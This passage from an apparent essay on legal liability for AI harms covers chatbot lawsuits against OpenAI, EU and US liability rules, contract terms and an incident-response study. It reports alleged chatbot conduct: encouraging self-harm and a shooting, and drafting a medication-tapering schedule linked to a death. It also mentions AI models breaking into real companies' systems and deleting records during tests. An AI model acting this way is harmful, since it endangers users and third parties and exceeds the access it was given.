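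Plaintiffs mostly rely on negligence and strict product liability. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for instance, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was defective because it wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)). To win on that basis, they have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, even though its words caused the harm. They will probably do better by challenging design choices, such as how readily the model agrees with users, than individual sentences it writes.

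Plaintiffs must also prove causation, which is difficult when a person was already ill or in distress. A parent might show from the chat logs that the chatbot encouraged a child over many weeks, but OpenAI can reply that the outcome would have been the same without it. Causation may be easier to prove in the suit over an epilepsy patient's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the parents' claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive. If the logs contain the schedule and she followed it, there are few steps between ChatGPT's advice and her death.

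Causation is harder to prove when a user attacks somebody else. A woman is suing OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the logs contain a clear description of his plans, OpenAI's claim that it couldn't have known becomes much weaker.

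Judges have so far mostly decided where these cases should proceed. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit because a similar case was under way in state court. The judge refused in April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

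Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were not, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. A state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so these cases may be easier to win. But they may do less for the families, since penalties often go to the state.

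### The EU's rules on compensation

The AI Act gives injured people very little help in getting compensation. The Munich court noted that it lets them complain to an authority but leaves their existing legal remedies as they are. Its Article 25 still affects who ends up in court, because it sets out three ways in which a deployer or another company can become the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trade mark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
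2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could become a provider without writing any code, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer would have the developer's duties for that system. Article 25 doesn't order anyone to pay damages, but a claimant could use a breach of those duties as evidence of carelessness. If a company becomes a provider by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, it and the original developer may agree in a contract to divide the duties differently.

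The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will govern compensation for many physical injuries caused by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether its 1985 predecessor covered software. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it still controls the product, for instance through updates. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer, much as under Article 25 of the AI Act.

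The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

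The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss by themselves. Even if it had applied to the cases above, it would not have helped Moffatt, who lost money; the applicants suing Workday, who allege discrimination; or the Munich publishers, whose reputation was damaged. OQ couldn't have used it over her loan either. The families suing OpenAI would have a better chance, though the company could point out that the directive's preamble excludes mere information from the meaning of "product".

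In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, courts would have presumed that the breach had caused the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. These rules could have helped people with discrimination claims, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement on it.

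The incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests have revived the idea. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament see a gap in the law here. They include Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

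The members of parliament seem to be right about compensation. The Product Liability Directive generally doesn't apply to a model that its developer is still testing and hasn't put on the market, and it doesn't cover the loss of data that people use for their work. A company whose records a model deleted during a test would have to rely on national law, and in most countries it would probably need to prove fault.

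### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses the argument that Rivers found remarkable. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to both developers and deployers.

Under California's AB 316, a claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what the Florida gunman planned is about foreseeability, so a law like AB 316 would not have barred that argument.

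A broader law, passed by Colorado in 2024, required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under it. Businesses objected to the cost, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. Anyone relying on the 2024 text would need to check whether it has since been amended or repealed.

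### Who pays in the end

A court's judgment doesn't always determine who bears the loss, because the developer and the deployer may have settled that in advance by contract. Three kinds of term are common. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party if someone sues it. A cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to one year's fees. An "as is" term means the seller makes no promises about how well the product works.

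Suppose rejected applicants win 600,000 over the deduction for career gaps. The court finds the developer and the employer equally at fault and holds each liable for the full amount, so the applicants can collect from either. If both companies can pay and the courts enforce the terms, the results under four contracts might be as follows.

| Contract between the companies | Applicants receive | Employer bears | Developer bears |
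|---|---|---|---|
| No terms about liability | 600,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Employer can recover at most 30,000, and the applicants collect from the employer | 600,000 | 570,000 | 30,000 |
| Employer indemnifies developer in full | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Developer indemnifies employer in full | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |

The applicants receive the same amount however the developer and the employer divide the liability, because a contract between the two companies doesn't bind applicants who never agreed to it. The companies can decide who reimburses whom, but they can't cancel a debt to the applicants. Some courts also refuse to enforce an indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing.

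The contract terms still affect whether harm is prevented. The developer could have removed the deduction for 20,000, far less than it would have cost 50 employers to correct their own scores. If its liability is capped at 30,000 per customer, the developer has less reason to look for such faults, and if the employers indemnify it in full, it has almost none. Employers with any bargaining power should therefore try to exclude discrimination and injury claims from the cap.

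An injured person who is also a customer may have accepted the company's terms herself. Air Canada tried to rely on its terms against Moffatt but didn't submit them as evidence, and it might have done better if it had. ChatGPT's users accept OpenAI's terms when they sign up. But many countries restrict terms that limit a company's liability to consumers for death or injury, and the new Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude liability to an injured person. The directive allows a manufacturer to agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from a small company that supplied defective software, which makes a single claim less likely to ruin a start-up.

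An indemnity protects a deployer only up to the amount the developer can pay. If the developer in the last row has 50,000 in the bank, the employer will still have to pay most of the 600,000. Insurance can fill this gap, but insurers may exclude losses from AI, and a policy for accidents may not cover discrimination. A deployer should check the developer's policy as well as its own before it relies on a promise of reimbursement. Insurers can also help prevent harm by asking for test results before they set a price, if they know enough about AI to judge those results.

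### Who responds after an incident

Most people who suffer harm never reach a court judgment, so how companies respond without one also matters. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors had tagged reports as containing a developer's or deployer's public response to an incident. The researchers read the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found that about 97% were not official responses. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians, or a spokesperson's remark to a journalist who had sought comment.

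Only five were official statements that a company made on its own initiative. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch. The companies promised to learn from what had happened, but they didn't explain what they had learned or what they would change.

Richards and colleagues found no sign that incidents draw more responses when it is obvious who was responsible. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database, but 29% of those with a response. Most of them involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people who wanted action. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and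 politicians called for new laws.

When two companies were involved, each could blame the other. An algorithm that a hospital used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Richards and colleagues found no responses in the cases where businesses had deployed another company's language model.

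Legal pressure seems to have improved responses to harm. The database contained seven incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer, users were harmed, and there was a response. In three of these, authorities had held the company to account under existing laws, such as those on trading or data. The responses in the other four were mostly slight. Detroit's police also changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Tentative evidence suggests that organisations get better treatment than individuals when they are harmed, since Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation.

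These numbers are too small to prove much, and the database depends on English-language news. It would also miss confidential payments to victims. But the findings suggest that people without a usable legal claim can expect little from a company's goodwill.

### Strict liability or negligence for AI agents?

Lawmakers who want to close the liability gap for AI agents have to choose between requiring victims to prove fault and making companies pay for whatever their agents do. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He points out that a company that is liable for a human writer's mistakes but not for an AI's has a reason to replace the writer with the AI. That argument supports treating human and AI mistakes alike, but it doesn't settle whether a company should pay when it took every reasonable precaution.

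Suppose a company develops an agent and runs it for its customers. The agent completes a million tasks a year and causes 100 accidents, each costing an outsider 5,000, for a total of 500,000. A safeguard would cost 200,000 and prevent half of the accidents. The company makes a profit of 400,000 before paying for the safeguard or any compensation.

The safeguard costs 200,000 and prevents 250,000 of harm, so the company will install it under either rule if victims can always prove fault. But outsiders can't easily prove what a developer should have done differently. If only 30% of victims can prove fault, a company without the safeguard expects to pay 150,000 in compensation, so it saves money by not spending 200,000 on the safeguard.

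| Rule | Does the company install the safeguard? | Company's profit | Loss that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and all victims can prove fault | Yes | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Negligence, and 30% of victims can prove fault | No | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes, if it stays in business | −50,000 | 0 |

This is the best case for strict liability. Victims need to prove only that the agent harmed them, and the company, which knows most about the agent, has to work out which precautions are worth their cost. Strict liability also makes the company consider whether to run the agent at all. With the safeguard, the agent does 250,000 of harm and brings in 200,000, so if nobody else benefits, the company should shut it down. Under negligence, the company would keep running it because other people bear the loss.

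The best argument for a negligence rule is that an agent often benefits people other than the company. If the agent also saves customers 300,000 that they don't pay for, shutting it down would destroy more value than it would save. The company could avoid the shutdown by raising its prices by a total of 50,000, which customers would probably accept. It couldn't do so if the benefits went to people who never pay it, such as patients who recover sooner because an agent helped find a treatment. A negligence rule also rewards a company for being careful, which matters when a deployer or a user could have prevented the accident more easily than the developer. Users could become careless if they were fully compensated whatever they did, though courts can reduce a payment when the victim was partly at fault.

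Whether strict liability or negligence is the better rule depends on who was harmed. The companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not chosen to use an agent, got nothing from the tests and could hardly have known what precautions the developer had left out. Strict liability seems fairer for outsiders like these, and it would let an injured company claim against whoever ran the agent without first working out which supplier had made the mistake. Negligence is probably the better rule between the developer and a business that buys an agent, chooses its permissions and ignores the instructions, because that business can negotiate a contract and controls part of the risk.
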